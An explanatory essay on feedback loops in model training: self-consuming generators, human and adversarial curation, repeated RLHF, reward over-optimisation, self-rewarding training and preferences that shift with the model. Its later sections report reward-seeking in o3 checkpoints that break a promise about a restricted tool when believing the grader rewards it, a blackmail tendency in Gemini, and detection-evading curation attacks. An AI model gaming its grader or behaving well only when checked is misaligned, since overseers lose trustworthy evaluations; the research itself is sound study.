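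A test of the idea used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An image generator began with 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on its own output. The verifier was a discriminator, a network that estimates how likely an image is to be real. For each digit, only the tenth of the images that it scored highest went into the next round. The strongest discriminator had trained on 60,000 real images, so it had much more information about digits than the generator did.

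FID, the usual measure of image quality, is a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. FID improved quickly, then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds in the best series. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without the filter, the images degraded severely. The filter prevented this collapse, as the task-based filter had in Guo and colleagues' language chains. With weaker discriminators, the gains were smaller and either stopped early or turned into losses. When the generator began with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented collapse.

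Another measure showed the reversal the theory predicts. It estimates how improbable unseen real digits are under the generator, so lower is again better. The score improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened to about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real data. FID kept improving in the same period. The discriminator accepted sharp, typical digits more often than unusual ones, so the generator produced convincing digits but covered less of the variety in real handwriting. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more images in each successive round changed how fast the score moved but hardly affected its final value.

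Yi and colleagues trained a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, to summarise news articles in one sentence. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and they retrained it on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its test score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering it stayed around its starting value. The score did not later fall, but the experiment could hardly have shown a decline caused by a biased verifier, because the test used the same word-overlap measure as the filter. A summary can score well on that measure and still get the facts wrong.

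### Selectors who want to do damage

A competitor could pay people to pick bad answers on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the selection model to a share $a$ of malicious users, whose picks follow a different reward $\tilde r$. With many candidates, their update implies that the genuine users' average of $e^r$ changes in each round by

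$$(1-a)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{\text{average of } e^{r}} \;+\; a\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e^{r},\,e^{\tilde r})}{\text{average of } e^{\tilde r}}.$$

The variance term is never negative. If the malicious users tend to like what the genuine users like, the covariance term is positive and the loop still ends at the genuine users' favourites. If the covariance is negative, this is no longer guaranteed.

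The loop can still work when the guarantee fails. Suppose genuine users prefer short answers by one point and attackers prefer long ones by one point. Short answers take over completely as long as fewer than 27% of users are attackers. With 40% attackers, the loop settles at 72% short answers. But attackers can have stronger preferences than genuine users. If they prefer long answers by three points, long answers don't disappear even when only about 3% of users are attackers.

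Wei and Zhang tested attacks on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who ranked its ten kinds of object, putting aeroplanes first and cars second. Attackers could target 20% of the comparisons. When they reversed comparisons at random, the model still drew a reasonable number of aeroplanes and cars, but results varied a lot between runs. When they chose the comparisons that would do the most damage, the model came to draw mostly the kinds that users liked least, such as horses and ships.

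The images did not look noticeably worse, so a check of picture quality would not have revealed the attack. The method also penalises picks that differ too much from normal ones, which makes the attack harder to detect. Developers could still discard unusual picks, but Wei and Zhang warn that this may also remove the genuine preferences of minorities.

### Selectors who disagree

The formula for attackers also applies to honest users with different tastes. If 60% of users prefer short answers by one point and 40% prefer long ones by one point, the loop again settles at 72% short answers. Long answers don't disappear, because the minority's picks have more effect as long answers get rarer. When few answers are long, nearly all the majority's picks go to short ones anyway, while minority users still choose the long ones they find.

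Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, reached a different result, because they assumed that the variation in taste affects each candidate independently. This is closer to having a different person score each answer than to having one person choose from the whole set. With many candidates, the loop then maximises

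$$Q(x) = \text{average over people of } e^{\,\text{the reward each gives to } x}.$$

If the same 60% and 40% of users each give the style they like less a reward of zero, $Q$ is 0.6 × 2.72 + 0.4 = 2.03 for short answers and 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.69 for long ones. The odds of a short answer grow by a factor of 1.2 each round until long answers disappear. A company that fits one reward model to everyone's clicks and selects by its scores will also lose the minority's style. Letting individual users pick directly from the candidates is therefore a simple way to preserve some variety.

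Because $Q$ averages exponentials, strong enthusiasm from a few people can outweigh mild approval from everyone. If a fifth of people rate an answer 3 and the rest rate it 0, its $Q$ is 4.8. An answer that everyone rates 1 has a $Q$ of only 2.7, so it loses despite its higher average rating.

### What reference data do to a selection loop

Reference data preserve knowledge, as they do in a copying chain, and also bring back outputs that the selectors had filtered out. Suppose the kind of answer from the earlier example, which users prefer by one point, makes up 1% of both the reference data and the first model's output. With many candidates and 10% reference data in each round, its share settles at 84% instead of approaching 100%. It settles at 53% with 30% reference data, at 23% with 50%, and at 3% with 70%.

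Reference data therefore limit the loss of diversity and the harm from bad selectors, but also the benefit from good ones. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with reference data the average of $e^r$ still ends above its level in those data. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data if those data make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of the training data. When they made two-thirds of the data real in their experiment with the classifier's confidence, the ten kinds of object stayed about equally common, and the reward rose before levelling off.

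Zhao and colleagues proved that above the same threshold the loop reaches the same end point from any starting model. The threshold is half for two candidates and three-quarters for Midjourney's four. It is not known whether a loop with finitely many candidates always converges below the threshold. With unlimited candidates and some further conditions, any positive share of reference data is enough, provided that the data include some of the top-rated outputs. Such data could correct February's long-winded model, because users could then choose short answers written by people.

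Without reference data, a very small change in what selectors like can also completely change the end point. If two answers start at 50% each and users prefer one by 0.01 points, the odds of that answer reach 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 rounds. If a tenth of each round's data is reference data split evenly between the two answers, the same preference raises the preferred answer's share to only about 52%.

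This protection doesn't correct the selectors' errors. When Wei and Zhang added real images to the loop under attack, the mix of objects moved back towards that of the real images, but not towards what genuine users preferred. Undoing the attack would require information about those preferences, and ordinary photographs contain very little.

### Models that train on each other's selected outputs

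A model trained on data from the open internet also trains on text and images that people selected from the outputs of other companies' models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and selected outputs, including some outputs from the other model. If both use enough real data, the two models converge to a single stable point. Near that point, more selection for one model can make it worse by its own users' standards.

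They illustrate this with a stable point that repeated retraining would move away from, but the reversal can also happen in a loop that settles. Suppose a text model trains on a partner's text plus selected answers, which add one point of accuracy and one point of length. The partner learns from the text model and passes back 0.7 of any extra length but no extra accuracy. Its text also loses half a point of accuracy for every extra point of length in the text model's output. The text model's length rises by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points, and its accuracy changes by 1 − 0.5 × 3.3, or about −0.7 points. Without the partner, selection would have raised accuracy by one point.

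Zhang and colleagues experimented with two image generators, one whose simulated users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool colours. When no more than 30% of the first model's model-made data came from the second, raising the proportion of selected images in the first model's data from 50% to 60% made its images suit its users' taste better. In a setting where the second model supplied a larger share, the same increase made the images suit their taste worse, because more of the selected images came from the model whose users liked cool colours.

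They also proved that, above the threshold for stability, the effect of model-made data on a model's final score is at most proportional to their share of the training data. As with a single model, this limits both gains and losses. A developer who trains on selected text from the internet therefore needs to know who selected it and for what.

### What selection removes and what it installs

Selection works against the learner's bias but may not remove all of it. Yi and colleagues' learner had no prior. Suppose the learner in the level-of-detail example has the earlier prior centred on 20 and still gives the data a weight of 0.9. Its chain then ends at about 55 with the lenient checker centred on 70 and at about 63 with the strict one, instead of at 20. The checker's strictness now affects the end point as well as the speed, because the prior pulls the model down in every round and a strict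 checker pulls it back up more.

The learner's bias also survives in any trait the selectors ignore. If users choose answers for accuracy and don't care about humour, the model's humour will drift as it would in a copying chain, unless it is correlated with accuracy. If it is correlated, selection changes humour too, as it changed the mix of objects when the classifier was choosing only for confidence.

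Selection replaces the bias it removes with the selectors' own preferences, including their mistakes and any tastes too weak for a survey to detect. All of these results assume that those preferences stay fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption.

A company might do best to stop early, since the gains often come early. With the lenient checker and no prior, the best model appears after three or four rounds and scores close to the users' 80. But the company can't identify that round from the checker's acceptance rate, which rises from 79% for the first model to 93% for the third retrained model and about 95% once the series has settled at 70. It would have to ask the users again to learn that the model has passed 80.

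## Repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback

In every round of repeated RLHF, people compare the latest model's answers, unlike in a loop with a fixed checker. Repeated RLHF therefore has the best chance of reducing its own errors among the loops covered so far.

### Why a reward model wears out

Suppose users like 300-word answers best, and like an answer less the further its length is from 300 words. The first model writes answers of 100 to 200 words. Users prefer the longer ones, so the reward model learns that longer is better, which is true of every answer in its data. The language model then raises its score by writing more. Since the reward model has no data on long answers, its scores keep going up, and the language model ends up writing 700-word answers that score very highly but annoy users. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising after the quality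 it stands for has begun to fall.

In the second round, users compare the new answers and prefer 600 words to 700. A reward model trained only on these choices learns that shorter is better, and may push the next assistant back below 300 words. If the company pools the data from both rounds, the reward model has to fit users' preferences for 200 words over 100 and for 600 over 700, so the best length must lie between 150 and 650. In a third round, with answers of about 400 words, users prefer 350 to 450, which narrows the range to between 150 and 400.

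If users mistakenly click as though 500 words were best, they choose 450 words over 350 in the third round. The range then becomes 400–650 words, and the assistant settles near 500.

### Four rounds with a simulated evaluator

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds with small open models. The language model had 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and most of the reward models had 70 million. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people. Each round had four steps:

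1. The latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The large model picked the better answer in each pair.
3. A new small reward model learned from these choices, alone or together with earlier ones.
4. The language model trained for 6,000 steps to raise its score from the small reward model.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model was very weak, which left plenty of room for over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues measured it by comparing the small model's scores with the large model's, which they treated as the truth.

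In the first round, the large model's scores collapsed, falling below zero once the language model was about 200 units of Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. That is roughly the divergence produced by making every word of a 200-word answer 2.7 times as probable. When later rounds restarted from the original model, the large model's scores stayed positive even at that divergence. The small reward model's average scores also moved closer to the large model's from round to round.

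Pooling all the comparisons worked best. A mixed sample of old and new comparisons, the same size as the newest set, did only slightly better than the newest set alone. The amount of data probably mattered more here than the mixture of old and new, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others. The example with 300-word answers makes the mixture look more important than it probably was here.

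Averaging the reward models from several rounds worked hardly any better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, though, combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The starting model for each round also made a large difference. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When the language model continued from its latest version, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, so later training had few different answers to learn from. Starting each round from a model partway between the previous round's initial and final models allowed slow improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

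Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. The averages showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole spread of scores, the mismatch between the small and large models grew again in every round as the language model moved away from the answers in the data. In the earlier recursion, this is $d$, the new error that each round of training adds while correcting the old one.

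Fresh judgments can therefore reduce a reward model's own biases, which supports the hopeful view. But the experiment cannot show convergence on human values, because the simulated human had no errors relative to the target. The same large model chose between the answers and provided the final score. If it overrated long answers, a language model that learned to exploit this would have counted as an improvement.

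### How a slight taste for lists grows

Real evaluators have such tastes. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a large set of users' conversations, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger.

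This is weak evidence of bias in people, since longer and better-organised answers may also have been more useful. The test of GPT-4 was stricter, because the model chose between an answer with a given feature and the same answer with only that feature removed. It preferred the version with bold text 90% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with an affirmative tone 89%. Of these, the preference for an affirmative tone is the closest to sycophancy.

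A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model preferred lists in 51% of matched pairs. When they added biased examples amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. They then used several reward models to train Llama 3 8B with DPO. Llama already tended to use bold text and lists, and it used both more often after training, even with the reward model that had no added bias.

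These results come from offline training, which uses one batch of answers from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained online, which keep writing new answers for the reward model to score, exploit the biases especially easily. Learning to add a list is much easier than learning to improve an answer's content.

Under the RLHF formula, even a weak preference can have a large effect. Suppose the reward model scores answers with lists 0.1 points higher, which means people choose them 52.5% of the time, a preference hardly anyone would notice in a survey. With $\beta = 0.1$, one round at the optimum multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7. The earlier example of short answers had the same factor, but with a preference ten times as strong. If 20% of answers have lists at the start and each round continues from the last, 93% have them after four rounds.

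Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report similar growth in answer length in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds of DPO, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings to score the answers. Each round after the first started from the latest model's weights and used new answers written by that model. By the third round, answers were about four times as long as the original model's and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's.

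| Model | Wins against GPT-4 | Wins, adjusted for length | Wins on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% |

The two extra rounds nearly doubled the win rate on the main test but lowered it on the harder one. Some of the improvement was real, since the length-adjusted win rate also rose, but the raw win rate made it look much larger. Penalizing length in the second and third rounds kept answers about as long as GPT-4's and gave better results on both the length-adjusted win rate and the harder test than training without the penalty.

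Liu and colleagues kept one reward model throughout, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained a new one each round. Fresh comparisons would probably have stopped answers from growing past the length people choose, because few people want an answer that repeats itself for pages. The penalty worked because somebody had noticed the bias and knew how to measure it. Flattery is harder to penalise, because a developer needs some way to tell it from deserved praise.

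### Traits that the reward ignores

A trait can also spread when evaluators do not care about it, as humour could in a selection loop if it was correlated with accuracy. This is called *trait hitchhiking*, and evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. Let $s(x)$ measure how strongly an output $x$ has the trait, and let $w(x)$ be the output's probability after a round divided by its probability before. Since $w$ averages one, the change in the average trait is

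$$\Delta \bar{s} = \sum_x p(x)\,\bigl(w(x)-1\bigr)\,s(x) = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s).$$

Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers use headings, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the others. Each round of training rewards only correctness and makes each correct answer $e$ times as likely relative to the wrong ones. After one round, the share of answers with headings rises to 31.9%. If training continues on the same questions until every answer is correct, the share stops rising at 34%, because answers with headings no longer earn more reward than the others. But if each round uses new questions on which answers with headings again start out more accurate by the same margin, the share reaches 51% after ten rounds.

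*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tested the equation on a small system with a finite set of actions, which allows exact calculation. The reward depended on an action's quality but not on the trait, which was correlated with quality. The trait rose where the correlation was positive and fell where it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. The paper then applied the same method to small language models.

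Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and research groups, extends this kind of accounting. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. They want to replace arguments about which bad traits training might favour with measurements of the pressures at work.

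This could be useful to a developer running many rounds, who can measure the covariance between headings and reward in a single batch, when the trait has barely grown. But someone still has to think of the trait first and decide whether its growth is a problem.

### When the model is its own evaluator

Human judgments are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to do without them. In self-rewarding training, introduced in 2024, a language model judges its own answers and then trains on those judgments. This would be reasonable if judging an answer were easier than writing one. But the process adds no outside information, and *From Lists to Emojis* notes earlier findings that language models used as judges favour their own writing.

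An extreme case shows what self-preference does. Suppose the model scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability that it would have written it. The RLHF formula then gives

$$\pi_{\text{next}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two answers. A model that gives short answers 60% of the time gives them 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. An accidental lean of 50.5% grows to 99% after eight rounds, while a share of 49.5% shrinks to about 1%. The continual DPO runs of Roe and colleagues show the same runaway growth, except that here the preference comes from the model itself.

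Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. The model was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to one question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. After each answer, the model scored itself from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Most of the questions were about the model itself or moral dilemmas.

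Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, 30 times with each of two ways of asking for the score. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, some expressed love for the universe, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. One began saying that its answer deserved full marks, although training did not directly reward it for giving high scores.

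Since the starting model and the order of the questions were the same, chance must have produced much of the variety between runs. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a 2-billion-parameter model asked about its own nature is an unusual case. A larger model that judges answers against written criteria would be more constrained. Even so, the runs give reason not to treat agreement between a model and its own judge as a sign of progress, because each model was learning to satisfy its judge.

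### Learning what the grader rewards

Bold text and flattery are habits that please particular evaluators. A capable model might learn the more general approach of working out what the evaluator rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking and describe a way to measure it. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader, the process that scores the outputs, rewards what the developers want.

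The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned both on invented articles, textbooks and news reports. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the researchers calculated

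$$\text{gap} = (\text{rate when the grader favours it}) - (\text{rate when the developer favours it}),$$

where the rate is how often a copy shows the behaviour in question. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

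The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds results from 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use. In these tests too, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

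The invented documents might also have affected behaviour in other ways. In the promise test, both sets made the early version more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The researchers therefore checked the method on models whose motives they had some reason to know. A model trained by another group to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Models trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership each showed the largest gap for the party they had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

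The result concerns an unfinished model and an automatic grader, so it is only indirect evidence about RLHF. It may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 finding, but it suggests that this kind of training need not produce reward-seeking.

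The variety of tasks may explain some of the difference, though nobody has tested this. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each training step doubles the odds of whatever approach succeeded, and habits suited to one kind of task start out 1,000 times as common as guessing what the grader wants. After 12 steps on a single kind of task, the odds of both have doubled 12 times, so the habit is still far ahead. If the 12 steps are spread evenly over six kinds of task, the odds of each habit double only twice, while the odds of guessing what the grader wants double 12 times because it works on every kind. Guessing then gains a factor of 1,024 on each habit, which makes it slightly more common.

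If a model becomes reward-seeking, further rounds of training may not correct it. If developers catch it breaking promises and train against that, it may come to value keeping them, or it may learn that this grader checks for broken ones. It would pass the next test either way. This is an example of Gillen's objection about hidden faults. Better evaluators would improve a reward-seeking model's behaviour where it expected to be checked, but it would have no reason to behave the same way when it believed nobody was checking.

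### How much pretraining decides

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that how much of a language model's prior from pretraining, its first training on large amounts of text, survives depends partly on the later training method. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans. They wrote 25 rewordings of each training question and trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's.

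With every method, a model whose training data favoured one group favoured that group even more when answering questions the training had covered. Asking the models to reason first mostly removed this exaggeration. On questions the training had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction but less far. Once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples, adding more of its examples made little difference.

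The researchers then tried to undo the preferences in a Llama model. Ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of example answers could do this from any starting point. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the model close to where it began, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

The formula for preference training explains the difference. Balanced comparisons imply that both answers are worth the same, and if the rewards are equal, the best possible result of DPO is the starting model unchanged. For a model that picks one side 95% of the time to reach 50%, the share of comparisons favouring the other side has to be

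$$\frac{19^{\beta}}{1+19^{\beta}},$$

since its odds are 19 to 1. That is 57% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 95% with $\beta = 1$. A company that collected perfectly balanced judgments for many rounds could therefore preserve a lean it never wanted.

When training included GRPO, sometimes no mixture could restore balance. This is likely because GRPO learns from differences among the answers a model gives. If a model picks the minority answer 1% of the time and writes 16 answers per question, 85% of questions will have no minority answer to reward.

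*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar limit in small games where an agent could keep using a familiar key or switch to a hammer. When about one in 23 decisions in the pretraining data was a switch, reinforcement learning usually taught the model to switch when that was the better choice, and closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When switches were much rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the original habit and the model played worse than before. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes how reinforcement learning can have "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early advantages grow.

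None of this evidence gives a single figure for pretraining's share of a model's values. Liu and colleagues did not measure that share directly, but their first stage of fine-tuning moved agreement with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% on the questions it covered. Later training can therefore override pretraining almost completely where developers supply examples. The starting model probably matters more on questions without examples, where a company would also be least likely to notice its influence.

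A model can also get values from the model that wrote its training examples, rather than from the pretraining text or the evaluators. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not trained with reinforcement learning. They traced two of the traits, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written the examples. For some sets of questions, the traits disappeared when another model wrote the answers, but not when the questions were deleted. Liu and colleagues also found that political leanings passed from one model to another through training text that contained no opinion questions. Training on an earlier model's answers within an RLHF pipeline can therefore bring in that model's biases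 before people have judged anything.

The finished models resemble one another more than people do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other, and about half of a representative group of 21 varied less in their answers than any national population. The paper attributes this to alignment training. That is plausible, but models also share much of their pretraining text and are often trained on one another's outputs, and comparing finished models cannot separate these causes.

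Later training can also spread good traits beyond its examples. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. This is encouraging evidence that a few rounds of training in the right direction could carry over to new situations. However, a model that had learned to recognise what such tests reward might improve in the same way. A useful check would be to give these models contrasting beliefs about their graders and see whether their behaviour changes to match.

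## When people's preferences change along with the model

In the loops described so far, users' preferences stayed fixed while the model learned them. But someone who reads an assistant's long answers every day may come to like long answers. The model then learns from preferences it helped to form, and a close match between the model and the user no longer shows whether the model adapted to the user or the user adapted to the model.

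### Tastes that follow the output

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, by Xiukun Wei, Tian Xie and two colleagues at Ohio State University, extends the selection loop so that users' preferences shift a little towards what the new model produces after each round of picking and retraining.

A list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as length or tone, describes each output $x$, and a matching list of weights $w_t$ describes what users like in round $t$. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the reward $r_t(x)$. With many candidates for each pick, the share $p(x)$ of an output and the users' weights change as follows:

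$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{\tau r_t}},$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta \times (\text{average features of the new model's outputs}).$$

Users' picks make up a share $\eta$ of the training data, and reference data make up the rest. The number $\tau$ measures how consistently users pick what they prefer, and $\beta$ measures how fast they adapt.

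If answers are either long or short, a single number $g$ can describe users' preferences. It equals the reward for a long answer minus the reward for a short one, and lies between −1 and 1. Without reference data, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{\tau g}$, then moves $g$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the share of long answers minus the share of short ones.

Suppose February's assistant writes long answers 95% of the time, but users mildly prefer short ones and choose them from a mixed pair 62% of the time ($\tau = 5$, $g = -0.1$). If their preferences never changed, short answers would be in the majority by the sixth round and would eventually replace long ones. If their preferences do change, with $\beta = 0.1$, the share of long answers dips to 92% and then rises above 99% by the fifth round. Nearly everything users read in the first round is long, which wipes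 out most of their preference for short answers before it can change the model much. The assistant ends up writing only long answers, and users come to prefer them.

If users have no preference at first, even a small chance imbalance in the assistant's first answers can determine the outcome. An assistant that starts with 55% long answers reaches 99.8% after ten rounds, and one that starts with 45% falls to 0.2%.

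Wei, Xie and colleagues proved that without reference data, any single output is a possible end point, with users' preferences fully adapted to it. They also proved that an output locks in if it has a large enough early advantage and no other output has the same features. In the two-style example, their proof covers long answers only if these start above 87.5% and users already like them strongly. These conditions are stricter than necessary, because the equations also lead to lock-in from much weaker starts.

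### Who chooses the reference data

With enough reference data, the process ends at the same point wherever it starts. Suppose half the answers in the company's reference data are long and half are short. If the reference data make up half of each round's training data, there are still two end points, one with 73% long answers and one with 73% short answers. If they make up more than about 71%, the only end point is an even split.

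The general theorem requires far more. Its condition is

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, users' picks could make up no more than about 0.3% of the training data, and with $\tau = 5$, less than one part in ten billion. The theorem shows that some amount of reference data is enough, but a company could not use the theorem to decide how much to collect.

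A single end point also need not be a good one. If $Z$ is the average of $e^{\tau r}$ at the end point, the share of each output there is

$$p^{*}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z-\eta\,e^{\tau r(x)}}.$$

An output missing from the reference data has a share of zero, however much users once liked it. Suppose two companies start with the same users, and reference data makes up 90% of each company's training data. 80% of the first company's reference answers are long, and 80% of the second's are short. The first loop ends with 82% long answers, and its users choose the long answer 96% of the time when offered one of each. The second loop ends with the same percentages for short answers. Both companies could report that their assistant suits its users very well.

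Wei, Xie and colleagues explicitly treat reference data as a way to steer. In one experiment with an image generator, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and lorries each to keep at least 8% of the output, although the simulated users initially liked aeroplanes. An algorithm chose reference data made up almost entirely of those four kinds. When these data made up a third of the data in each round, all four were above 8% after 20 rounds. When the reference data were spread evenly over ten kinds of object, all four fell short, even when reference data made up half of each round.

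The main experiments are weaker evidence about changing preferences. Without reference data, a generator whose simulated users liked aeroplanes went from drawing aeroplanes about 10% of the time to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and one whose users liked cats shifted similarly towards cats. When photographs spread evenly across the ten kinds of image made up 90% of the training data, both generators kept drawing all ten about equally often. The language model GPT-2 behaved similarly with news articles, and after ten rounds with simulated users who liked sport, over 90% of the stories it wrote were about sport.

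But $\beta$ was only 0.01 in these runs, so after 20 rounds users' initial preferences still carried about 82% of the weight. The runs also compared users who wanted different things from the beginning, and selection with fixed preferences would have separated them too. In a more informative run with $\beta = 0.3$, users' taste for aeroplanes weakened at first as they adapted to the generator's mixed output, which slowed the rise of aeroplanes. Their taste recovered as aeroplanes became common, and the generator still ended up drawing mostly aeroplanes.

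### Do real people move?

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how people and AI influence each other's judgements in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. "Sad" was correct exactly half the time, and people chose it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

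Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces, and saw the network's answer to each set only after giving their own. They chose "sad" 50% of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61% of the time by the last of six blocks of trials. Because they gave their own answers first, they had picked up the network's bias and were not merely copying its individual answers.

The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it reproduced the 3-point lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it chose "sad" every time. Similarly, in a chain where each learner learns from the one before, learners who always choose their single best estimate turn a slight lean into near-certainty when their data are weak.

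People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. The share of "sad" answers rose to 55% by the last block when they saw the network's answers but believed a person gave them, and also rose to 55% when they saw people's answers but believed an AI gave them. Nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment shows people influencing the network once and the network influencing people once, and a continuing loop is an inference. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the bias lasted.

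They found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After people viewed a series of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, they chose white men as most likely to be financial managers 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

### Assistants that take sides

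Opinions can shift as well as perceptions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side, and it changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it.

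*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which users' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with such an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it offers, which may explain the shift.

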